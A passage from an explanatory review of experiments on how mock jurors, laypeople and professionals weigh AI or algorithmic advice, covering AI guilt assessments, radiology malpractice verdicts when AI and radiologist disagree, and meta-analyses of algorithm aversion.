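The two columns come from different groups, since each person gave only one judgement on this scale per case. The wrong assessments shifted the average by 9 or 10 points, and both shifts were statistically significant. The correct ones shifted it by 2 or 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct advice helps less than it seems to, while wrong advice does real harm. But part of the contrast may come from the cases, because a matching AI assessment adds little when all five witnesses already agree.

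With a shift of this size, the AI's mistakes in these very clear cases would be more likely to free a guilty defendant than to convict an innocent one. When the AI wrongly assessed a defendant as guilty, the average was still only 28, far below what anyone should need to convict. A wrong assessment of innocence, though, could move some jurors who were nearly sure of guilt below the level they require. The balance might change if the witnesses disagreed and many jurors were already close to convicting.

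### Whether judging first protects people

There is only weak evidence that committing to a judgement first helps people resist a mistaken AI, as Agudo and colleagues expected it would. In their first experiment, 66% of the people who judged first agreed with the witnesses, but only 43% still did once they saw the AI's wrong answer. That was not significantly higher than the 34% among people who saw the AI's answer first, although with groups this small the experiment could have missed a difference of more than 20 points.

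The second experiment's results were less encouraging. When the AI's assessment was on the screen, only 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the assessment first. The shares who accepted at least one wrong assessment were also similar, at 21% and 24% respectively.

Having people make a judgement before seeing the AI's did not clearly reduce its influence on their final judgement. Agudo and colleagues cite two other experiments with better results. In one, by Green and Chen, people forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they made a forecast before seeing the algorithm's. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal before seeing an AI's answer were less likely to follow its mistakes. Answering first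 may help in some tasks, but a court could not rely on it as a safeguard.

A court would find it hard to have jurors form their own judgment before hearing a machine's conclusion, because they usually hear it along with the rest of the evidence. That makes them closer to the mock jurors who saw the AI's advice first. A mixed panel could ask its lay judges to write down the sentence they would give before showing them an AI's recommendation, because the recommendation is advice for the deliberation rather than evidence from a witness.

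### How much weight the AI deserved

These experiments test automation bias more directly than a comparison of sources can, because the testimony clearly supported one conclusion and the AI contradicted it. Agudo and colleagues could therefore measure how far people moved in the wrong direction.

Even so, being misled by a wrong answer is not always a bias. The AI was right in two cases out of three, and someone who knew that could reasonably give it some weight. If its errors had nothing to do with the witnesses' errors, an assessment of "guilty" should double the odds of guilt, since such an AI would give it for two thirds of guilty defendants and one third of innocent ones:

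before the AI's assessment: 18% guilt, or odds of 0.22

after the AI says guilt is likely: 0.22 × 2 = 0.44, or about 31% guilt

Participants in the experiment averaged 28. In the opposite case, the same calculation lowers 80% to about 66%, and participants averaged 71. If their answers can be read as probabilities, they moved slightly less than this ideal reasoner would have.

The calculation works only if the AI had information beyond the five statements, such as phone records. If it had only those statements, it had nothing to add, and participants should not have changed their judgments at all. The experiment shows that incorrect AI advice can shift people's judgments away from clear testimony. Whether participants trusted the AI more than its accuracy warranted depends on what information they reasonably believed it had.

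Agudo and colleagues contrast their participants' low compliance with officials' use of RisCanvi, a real system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia and was the model for the experiments' confirm-or-modify screen. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. These two figures alone can't establish extreme automation bias, because if RisCanvi rates most prisoners as low risk and most of them never reoffend, officials could agree with it nearly all the time and usually be right. A more useful figure would be how often officials accept its mistakes, the equivalent of what the experiments measured.

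Agudo and colleagues did not include a human adviser. A detective who contradicted five witnesses and said the defendant was guilty might also have shifted people's judgments by 10 points. Howard's face-matching volunteers gave about the same weight to worthless labels from a person as from a computer, so the influence of a wrong assessment may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine.

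## Malpractice trials in which AI and the radiologist disagree

The Spanish participants read an AI's opinion of whether a defendant was guilty, but in a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis, the AI's opinion is part of the events that jurors have to judge. In these cases, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, has reported that a scan looked normal, software has examined the same scan, and the patient has come to serious harm. An American jury must decide whether the radiologist was careless. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that there are few legal precedents for how AI might change this decision, so researchers have turned to simulated cases.

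### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published two such experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,334 American adults acted as mock jurors. There were two cases, each with five versions, and about 133 people per version. The radiologist missed an abnormality while working without AI, with an AI that also missed it, or with an AI that flagged it. The other two versions repeated the ones with AI and added an error rate. The jurors did not deliberate. They answered one yes-or-no question: whether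 the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In the brain bleed case, the 23-point difference between an AI that flagged the bleed and one that missed it was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001). In the cancer case, Xi and Shroff report *p* = 0.04 for the difference between 78.7% and 65.2%. An AI that also missed the abnormality made no significant difference compared with no AI (*p* = 0.33 for the bleed and 0.77 for the cancer).

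Xi and Shroff's summary gives 50.0% first as the result for the version without AI and then as the result for the version in which the AI missed the bleed. The second is correct, since Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants sided with the patient half of the time when neither the AI nor the radiologist found the bleed. The table lists the cancer figures in the same order. The two cancer figures are less than 2 points apart, so swapping them would change little.

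### Does disagreement hurt more than agreement helps?

The results suggest an asymmetry, in which an AI that contradicts the radiologist does more damage in court than an AI that agrees does good. Testing this means measuring both effects from the version without AI. Let *N* be the share who sided with the patient when there was no AI, *A* the share when the AI agreed with the radiologist, and *D* the share when it disagreed. Then:

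harm from disagreement: *D* − *N*

help from agreement: *N* − *A*

asymmetry: (*D* − *N*) − (*N* − *A*) = *D* + *A* − 2*N*

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI disagreed with the radiologist than when there was no AI, and 6.3 points lower when the AI agreed. In the cancer case, it was 13.5 points higher and 1.7 points lower. Disagreement therefore had a larger effect than agreement, by 10.3 points for the bleed and 11.8 for the cancer. Lack of room on the scale can't explain this difference, because more than half of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, which left more room for the rate to fall than to rise.

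However, the average asymmetry of 11 points could be due to chance. Any error in *N* counts twice in the calculation, so with about 133 people per version, the margin of error is roughly 20 points for each case and 14 points for the average of the two. Only the effect of disagreement was significant, but that does not show that the effects of disagreement and agreement differ in size. Detecting an asymmetry of 11 points in a single case with 80% power would take nearly 900 people per version.

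Older experiments with simpler decision aids do not settle the question either. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006) found the opposite asymmetry. In it, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. Participants found the doctor less at fault if he had agreed with a computer aid, or had followed it against his own opinion. If he had gone against the aid, they blamed him about as much as a doctor who had not used one. However, participants rated fault and did not give a verdict. Most people in 2006 had also probably never heard of a doctor consulting such a program, so ignoring one may not have seemed to break any norm.

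*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008) used a much more realistic trial, mailed on DVD to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. The doctor had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis, and in some versions he used the Alvarado score, a points system based on the patient's symptoms. Using the aid did not affect whether mock jurors thought he had met the standard of care. But among those who found him liable, those who saw him defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment than those who saw him follow it.

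An earlier conference abstract on the same trial, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), is less reassuring for doctors. Its 655 mock jurors were significantly more likely to find the doctor liable if he ignored a high score, which pointed to appendicitis. This resembles the case of a radiologist who overrules an AI's flag. The later abstract does not mention this result, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The finding about punishment is also limited because it rests on the 249 people who had already decided against the doctor. Those who found a doctor liable for defying the aid may have differed from those who found one liable for following it.

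### The jurors knew that the AI was right

Participants in Bernstein's experiments knew that the patient had a brain bleed or a cancer, so they knew that an AI that flagged it was right and an AI that found nothing was wrong. Even someone who thinks medical AI is worthless could see that it was correct when it flagged the problem. Because participants didn't have to decide whether to believe the AI, the results don't show whether jurors trust machines, although Bettelheim introduces them by saying that people have a "baked-in assumption" that AI is never wrong.

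In the invented burglary trial, the program's match is a reason to believe that the camera recorded the defendant. In the malpractice cases, the truth about the scan was settled, and the question was whether the radiologist had been careless. If the AI flagged the abnormality, it was visible enough to detect, and the radiologist had a warning and overruled it. Jurors could find against the radiologist for either reason without trusting the software much.

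Knowing the outcome also creates hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois. Berlin observed that once somebody points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it, especially when the patient has died of cancer.

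All of Bernstein's participants knew about the harm, so hindsight alone can't explain why the versions differed. It could still have magnified the effect of the AI's flag, because jurors knew the flag was correct and the radiologist had to decide without knowing. How careless it was to overrule the AI depends on how often it raises false alarms, which most jurors would have to guess. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving participants the AI's error rates reduced the effect of its disagreement, which suggests that some had assumed it was more reliable. This part of the experiment comes closest to measuring trust in the machine.

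Unlike the Spanish experiments, this design can't reveal automation bias, because the AI was never wrong when it contradicted the radiologist. A test of automation bias would need a case in which the two sides dispute what the scan showed. For example, the patient in the bleed case might have received a clot-dissolving drug, and the defence could argue that the drug caused the bleeding after a clear scan. Jurors would then have to decide whether the bleed was already there at the time of the scan, and the AI's flag would be evidence that it was.

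### An AI that advises on treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented 2,000 American adults with a different kind of malpractice case, in which a doctor chooses a dose of chemotherapy after consulting an AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and added two German groups. The laypeople imagined being jurors, while the German physicians imagined being the medical expert in the case, because German courts appoint independent experts whose opinion is often decisive.

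The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues group the results by what the AI recommended, but the table groups them by what the doctor did, so each pair of columns compares the same treatment when the AI did and did not recommend it.

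| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The AI's support raised Americans' ratings of the doctor by 0.42 points for both the standard and the nonstandard dose, and both differences were significant. Among Germans, it made a significant difference to laypeople only when the doctor gave the standard dose, and to physicians only when the doctor gave the nonstandard one. No group rated a doctor more favorably for going against the AI.

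None of these doctors worked without AI, so the study can't separate how much disagreeing with the AI hurt them from how much agreeing with it helped. Hindsight is also a problem, because the researchers told participants that the doctor's treatment had caused the patient's decline. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice had therefore passed up a dose that might have worked out better, while one who accepted it had at least followed a recommendation. Participants could reach both judgements by treating the AI like any other second opinion.

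### Reading the scan twice

In 2026 Bernstein's group tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the experiment, which the researchers published in *Nature Health*. Online, 282 adults read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no evidence of a bleed. Another doctor then gave a drug that made the bleed worse, and the patient suffered irreversible damage.

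In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with its feedback, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people who read about the single reading, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read about the double reading. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the increase calculated from the counts is about 41%. The absolute difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

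This result is more informative about what jurors were judging than the first two experiments. In both versions, the same AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. Only the radiologist's procedure changed, yet the verdicts moved about as far as they had between an AI that flagged the bleed and one that missed it. If participants had sided with the patient only because they trusted the AI over the doctor, a second look should not have helped the radiologist so much. The rate after a double reading was also close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments had different participants.

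Mock jurors may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an independent opinion before seeing the AI's. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but knew about the flag from the start, would help separate these explanations. It is also unknown whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer, and said that each practice would have to weigh the extra time against the legal protection. Radiologists could also protect themselves by ordering a follow-up scan whenever the AI flags something, but Bernstein told Bettelheim that such defensive medicine could raise costs and make patients anxious.

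### If a second radiologist had disagreed

Bernstein's experiments don't show that the disagreement mattered because it came from a machine. If a colleague had looked at the same scan and reported a bleed, a radiologist who overruled the colleague would also have ignored a correct warning, and jurors might have sided with the patient just as often.

A second radiologist's disagreement may even hurt the defence more than an AI's. AJMC reports that participants in the 2026 study read a definition of the duty of care, which requires the skill that radiologists ordinarily use. A second radiologist who sees the bleed is direct evidence of what an ordinary radiologist can see, whereas an AI may pick up patterns that no careful human would notice. For the same reason, a second radiologist who also missed the bleed should help the defence more than an AI that missed it. If jurors reason this way,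 agreement between two radiologists might help the defence as much as disagreement hurts it, and the asymmetry would disappear.

The closest evidence that compares AI with humans comes from accounting. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied auditors who had a long list of irregularities in a company's records and could check only some of them. Jurors judged the auditors more negligent when an AI chose which ones to check than when human members of the audit team did. This looks like algorithm aversion, though the auditors were relying on the AI. A juror who thinks such reliance is careless might be more forgiving of a doctor who ignores an AI.

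Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes another study that compared AI with people working alone. Participants assigned more responsibility, and were more likely to take legal action, when a harmful event at a hospital involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. But this study also concerns blame for using AI, and it doesn't show how people would judge a doctor who overruled a colleague.

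Bernstein's brain bleed case could easily be extended to compare an AI with a second radiologist. In one version, the radiologist would overrule the AI's flag, and in another, the second radiologist's flag, with the same wording and stated error rate. In a third version the AI would miss the bleed, in a fourth the second radiologist would miss it, and a fifth would include neither. If 73% of mock jurors sided with the patient after the AI's flag, the study would need up to about 520 people in each of the two versions with a flag to detect a difference of 8 percentage points in either direction, roughly four times as many as in Bernstein's group.

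## Why the results differ

The table lists the main experiments in order of publication. "Machine ahead" means that participants gave more weight to the machine than to the person it was compared with, or rated the machine higher. "Person ahead" means the reverse.

| Experiment | Participants | Machine | Comparator | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss and Sales | Undergraduate mock jurors | Actuarial prediction, presented by an expert | Clinical opinion | Rating of dangerousness | Person ahead |
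| Scurich and Krauss | 362 online mock jurors | Actuarial risk group, presented by an expert | Clinical opinion based on the same facts | Vote to confine | No clear difference |
| Koehler and colleagues | Laypeople, some of them real jurors, as mock jurors | Advanced equipment used by an examiner | Examiner with simpler equipment | Strength of evidence, verdict | No difference |
| Howard and colleagues | 223 volunteers matching faces, not jurors | "Computer" label | "Human" label | Judgement of whether faces match | No clear difference |
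| Hayashi and colleagues | Members of the public as mock jurors | AI sentencing adviser | Human experts | Agreement with the suggested sentence | Person ahead for heavier sentences |
| Rogers and VanderPlas | 569 mock jurors | Bullet-matching algorithm that supports an examiner | The same examiner alone | Ratings, verdict | No clear difference |
| Mok and colleagues | 179 online workers, not jurors | Statistical model | Credit analyst | Ratings (stated trust) | Person ahead |
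| Agudo and colleagues | 410 laypeople judging guilt | AI's estimate of guilt | None | Judgement of guilt | People moved towards the AI when it was wrong |
| Kennedy and colleagues, forecasts | 1,019 police and legal professionals | Algorithm | Experienced judge, survey of peers | Weight of advice | Machine slightly ahead of the judge, further ahead of the survey |
| Kennedy and colleagues, warrants | The same professionals | Facial recognition program | Eyewitness, anonymous informant | Willingness to issue a warrant | Level with the eyewitness, ahead of the informant |
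| Kennedy and colleagues, sentences | The same professionals | Algorithm | Judge, probation officer, prosecutors | Length of sentence | Level with the judge, behind the probation officer |
| Watamura and colleagues | 1,647 Japanese adults as mock jurors | AI trained on case law | Veteran judge | Prison or suspended sentence | No clear difference |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 1,334 mock jurors | AI that flagged or missed an abnormality | No AI | Verdict on the radiologist | More verdicts against a radiologist who overruled the AI |

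The experiments by Koehler, Rogers and VanderPlas, Agudo, and Bernstein could not have shown a preference for machines or people, because none of them replaced a person with a machine. Of the nine remaining comparisons, only four used mock jurors, two on dangerousness and two on sentencing. Across all nine, there were preferences in both directions, and several comparisons showed no preference.

### How good the human seems

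People can trust an algorithm more than a layperson but less than a specialist, so results can differ depending on which human a study compares it with. The best-known evidence that people prefer algorithms comes from experiments that compared them with unspecified people. In one, Logg and colleagues asked 202 adults to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same second estimate, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. The weight of advice averaged 0.45 among people who read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and 0.30 among those who read that it was the average of earlier guesses. The gap was about as large when people forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21).

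The same team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given the algorithm's advice about 12 points more.

How good a human adviser sounds can affect people's judgments as much as whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. That 16-point range matches the largest gap between algorithm and person above, so a more impressive human might have cancelled the algorithm's advantage.

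*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, gives more direct evidence. It compares responses to AI and to humans using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative *d* means that people preferred the human. Overall, *d* was −0.21, which is small. If one person rated a human and another rated an AI, the first would give the higher rating about 56% of the time. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, *d* was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference between the two figures, but the studies that used experts may also have differed in other ways.

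This explanation fits the three experiments on professionals well. The algorithm did best against a survey and an anonymous informant, did about as well as a judge or an eyewitness, and did worse than a probation officer. The explanation also fits Mok's result, since a credit analyst specializes in loans. But it can't explain why a veteran judge had no more influence than an AI in Watamura's murder cases, or why an experienced judge came slightly behind the algorithm in the forecasting experiment. It also implies that a computer should have done better than Howard's unnamed "human", though that experiment was too small to rule out such an advantage.

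### What people say and what they do

The results may also differ because people say they distrust machines but follow them anyway, so that ratings show aversion and decisions do not. Mok's experiment, the only one of the nine comparisons to rely entirely on ratings, did find a preference for the person. Some of the professionals also complained about algorithms whose advice they then followed. But the clinical opinion influenced the students in Krauss and Sales's experiment more, even though they rated the two kinds of testimony as equally scientific.

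The meta-analyses give this explanation little support. In *Descriptive Statistics*, *d* was −0.14 for studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies, and the difference went the other way. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.

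A further meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who had to decide whether to take advice preferred human advice, while people who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. For example, a person might admire a diet plan written by AI but still prefer to follow a dietitian's.

Jurors fall between these two groups because they make the decision but it affects someone else. In the same meta-analysis, the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision had little personal relevance. If that holds in court, jurors may be more open to a machine's conclusion about a stranger than to a machine's advice about their own health. Mock jurors, whose verdicts affect nobody, may be even more open to it.

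### Calculation and human judgement

People may trust machines with facts and figures but not with matters of feeling. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, reported in full in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*. In one, they ran online advertisements for financial or dating advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6% of people clicked on the algorithm's advertisement and 1.8% on the human's. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5% and 2.1%.

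People's reliance on an algorithm can depend as much on how a task is described as on the task itself. In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues asked people how far they would rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance scored 0.41 when people were told that share prices depend on numerical indicators, but 0.22 when they were told that prices depend on feelings and intuition. The difference almost disappeared among people who had first read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions.

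These findings conflict with an experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which 286 people predicted how much a stranger called Julia or Mike would like a possible date. Participants again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to other people's (0.38 against 0.26). Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. People who click on a dating advertisement presumably want a partner, whereas Logg's participants only had to guess a stranger's taste on a numerical scale. The alternative to the algorithm was also a human adviser in the advertisement study, but the average guess of 48 people in Logg's.

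Later meta-analyses do not show a clear divide between objective and subjective tasks. In *Descriptive Statistics*, *d* was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate 93 kinds of decision for how much logic and emotion each involved. Even for decisions rated high in logic and low in emotion, people did not prefer AI (*d* = −0.17).

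Two other ratings predicted preferences much better: whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task, and whether the task seems to require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Qin and colleagues divided the decisions at the median of each rating, and the table gives *d* for the resulting groups.

| | Less need for individual attention | More need for individual attention |
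|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred AI only when it seemed capable and the individual's circumstances seemed unimportant. MIT Sloan's examples are forecasting a product's sales and working out when an artist painted a picture. Comparing two fingerprints is a similar task, so mock jurors might well prefer a program to an examiner if they think software is good at it. A fingerprint experiment could test this prediction, but nobody seems to have run one.

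Predicting whether one man will be violent, or choosing his sentence, seems to demand much more individual attention. This fits Krauss and Sales's result, as well as Hayashi's experiment, in which participants deferred more to human experts on heavy sentences. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, a set of four studies of investment advice, professionals thought that AI could use explicit knowledge, such as recorded facts, but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which people have trouble putting into words. The impression a psychologist forms during a six-hour interview is largely tacit knowledge.

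The forecasting experiment on professionals is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they also had to judge whether an individual would commit a new crime, and they gave the algorithm slightly more weight than the judge. Watamura's mock jurors showed no preference for the judge either, even in a highly individual case, the sentencing of a woman who had killed an abusive husband. Krauss and Sales's result may instead reflect how vivid clinical testimony is.

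### Mistakes that people have watched

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people used details from business students' applications to forecast how successful the students would be, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Some participants saw how the model did on 15 students, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

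People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average and their own missed by about 27. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on their own forecasts. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was above 3.0 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had.

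Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when 354 people chose between the model and another participant. This is closer to a juror's position because their own reputations were not at stake. They also found it with a model that ranked American states by their number of air passengers, even though people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. These people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that tested this, the difference could have been due to chance.

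People's expectations partly explain this. Anyone who thought a statistical model would be nearly exact had reason to be disappointed by misses of 23 points. But the only alternative was a human forecaster, who did worse. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most of them bet on the human.

Participants in this work who had not seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in the human, so the work does not prove that people dislike algorithms in general, though it is often cited as proof. Logg and colleagues repeated that part of the air passenger study with 403 people, none of whom saw any results first. Among those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, as did 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves.

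Mok's results fit Dietvorst's account closely, because ratings of the model and the analyst were about equal until the first mistake. Mistakes may also explain why working judges often overrule risk scores, since a judge may remember a defendant rated low-risk who went on to commit a serious crime. But most participants in the table's experiments never learned whether the machine was right, so mistakes can't explain the differences among those experiments. Krauss and Sales's students, for example, preferred the clinician before any forecast had failed.

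### A person who stands behind the machine

Support from an expert does not seem to explain why the machine did better in some studies than in others. Experts presented the statistical forecasts in both experiments on dangerousness, whereas Howard's volunteers, Watamura's mock jurors and the professionals received the machine's conclusion without anyone defending it. Yet the machine did worst in one of the dangerousness experiments and best among the professionals, who had only a few lines of text.

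The lack of a person in charge may matter more when the machine makes the decision itself. *Descriptive Statistics* gives a *d* of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. A program that reports a facial match to a jury has little autonomy, because the jurors can reject its conclusion. This may be why many of the courtroom comparisons found little difference.

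It may also explain a figure that seems to contradict them. Across 28 results on law and public safety, *d* was −0.45, more than twice the overall average. That category covers studies of whether a robot judge seems fair and of AI in policing. People can object to a machine sentencing a defendant and still give weight to a machine's comparison of two photographs.

The name researchers use for the machine probably explains much less. The same meta-analysis found similar figures for "algorithms", "assistants" and "systems", ranging from −0.17 to −0.24. Only the figure for robots was very different, at −0.83. Hayashi's adviser was a robotic system, but mock jurors often agreed with it.

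### Familiarity

If people distrust machines because they are new, aversion should have faded as software became part of daily life. The figures in *Descriptive Statistics* broadly show this decline. The average *d* was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the newer studies, people judged AI about as competent as a human (0.02), but still felt slightly worse about it (−0.17) and were slightly less willing to use it (−0.19).

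The latest studies in that meta-analysis appeared in 2023, so most of their participants had probably never used a capable chatbot. Researchers may also have changed the tasks and machines they studied, which would produce a trend even if nobody's attitude changed. Familiarity doesn't always increase trust. MIT Sloan reports that aversion was stronger in countries where more people use the internet. In one of Logg's experiments, people who were more confident that they knew what an algorithm is gave less weight to advice from any source.

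A newer meta-analysis, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the setting still matters. It found stronger aversion to AI in luxury and high-stakes travel, and weaker aversion in standardised hotels. Tourists sometimes preferred AI in embarrassing situations, where a machine would not judge them. A general rise in familiarity would not produce these differences.

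The studies' dates explain only some of the differences in the table. Krauss and Sales found a preference for the human expert in 2001, and Watamura's team found none in experiments run in December 2023. But Guy and Edens found little sign of that preference in 2003, and Mok's participants favoured the human analyst twenty years later. Jurors' familiarity with a type of evidence may matter more than their familiarity with computers. The large gap between the results for fingerprint and voice matches suggests this, though human experts made all of those matches.

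### Enthusiasts and sceptics in the same sample

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* describes a study in which Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024) asked 1,010 people to judge eyewitnesses who had picked someone out of a line-up. Each eyewitness sounded confident and cited either a feature ("I remember his eyes") or simple recognition ("I remember him"). People tend to think a witness who mentions a feature is less likely to be right, and participants without AI help showed this bias.

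Other participants also saw an AI's prediction of how likely the identification was to be correct. The bias disappeared among those who rated the AI as very useful, but remained strong among those who distrusted it. Some participants also saw a graphical explanation, but Palo Alto University reports that the prediction alone was more effective.

Kelso's team measured how useful participants found the AI but didn't vary this experimentally, so those who found it useful may have differed from the others in other ways. Some may have called the AI useful because it agreed with them. The study also had no human adviser, and participants rated the accuracy of identifications without reaching a verdict. The AI's predictions ranged only from 63% to 86%, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a prediction that a witness was probably wrong.

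Even so, the result suggests how two sound experiments could disagree. An experiment that recruited many enthusiasts would find a large effect of AI, while one with many sceptics would find little. If enthusiasts prefer a machine and sceptics prefer a human, a mixed sample could show no average difference even though most people in it had a preference. This is plausible for the professionals, whose comments on the algorithm were both warmer and harsher than their comments on human advisers.

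Results differ partly because participants differ in professional experience. Logg and colleagues gave identical forecasting advice to 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, when the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. Police and legal professionals also discounted advice heavily, but they slightly preferred the algorithm's. Jurors normally have neither kind of professional experience, so the results for laypeople are probably the better guide.

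### Small samples and blunt measures

Some of the disagreement may come from sample size and measurement rather than psychology. An experiment needs about 215 people per group (roughly 15.7 ÷ *d*²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical preference for a human expert (*d* = −0.27). Howard's and Mok's groups were about half that size, and Scurich and Krauss had even fewer people in each version. Rogers and VanderPlas had enough people, but scale compression could have hidden a difference.

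In groups the size of Mok's, a gap must be at least about 0.29 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The gap of 0.53 for whether a bank should use the predictor may therefore exaggerate the true difference. But the drop after the first mistake agrees with Dietvorst's much larger body of evidence.

Watamura's result is harder to attribute to chance, because each experiment compared two groups of about 400 people and should have detected a clear preference for either adviser. The forecasting experiment was also more sensitive than most because each professional judged eight defendants, which helps explain how it could detect such a small advantage for the algorithm.

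Chance plays a much smaller part in the wider research. *Descriptive Statistics* attributes about 96% of the variation between results to real differences between studies, and only about 4% to random variation from limited samples. It estimates that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI. The average of −0.21 is therefore a poor guide to the result of any particular courtroom experiment.

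Watamura and colleagues suspected that journals prefer to publish studies that find aversion to machines, but the evidence is mixed. Qin and colleagues compared published and unpublished results for each of the three types of decision where people preferred humans. Published studies reported more aversion in one type, less in another, and did not differ significantly in the third.

### When more weight is the right weight

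None of these explanations says how much weight a machine's conclusion deserves. Suppose that a program and an examiner each detect 90% of true matches. The program wrongly reports a match for 1% of pairs that come from different people, and the examiner does so for 2%. Before the match, the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant is the person in the picture at 1 to 100. Each match multiplies those odds by the share of true matches detected, divided by the false match rate:

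program: (1 ÷ 100) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) = 0.90, or a probability of 0.90 ÷ 1.90 = 47%

examiner: (1 ÷ 100) × (0.90 ÷ 0.02) = 0.45, or a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 31%

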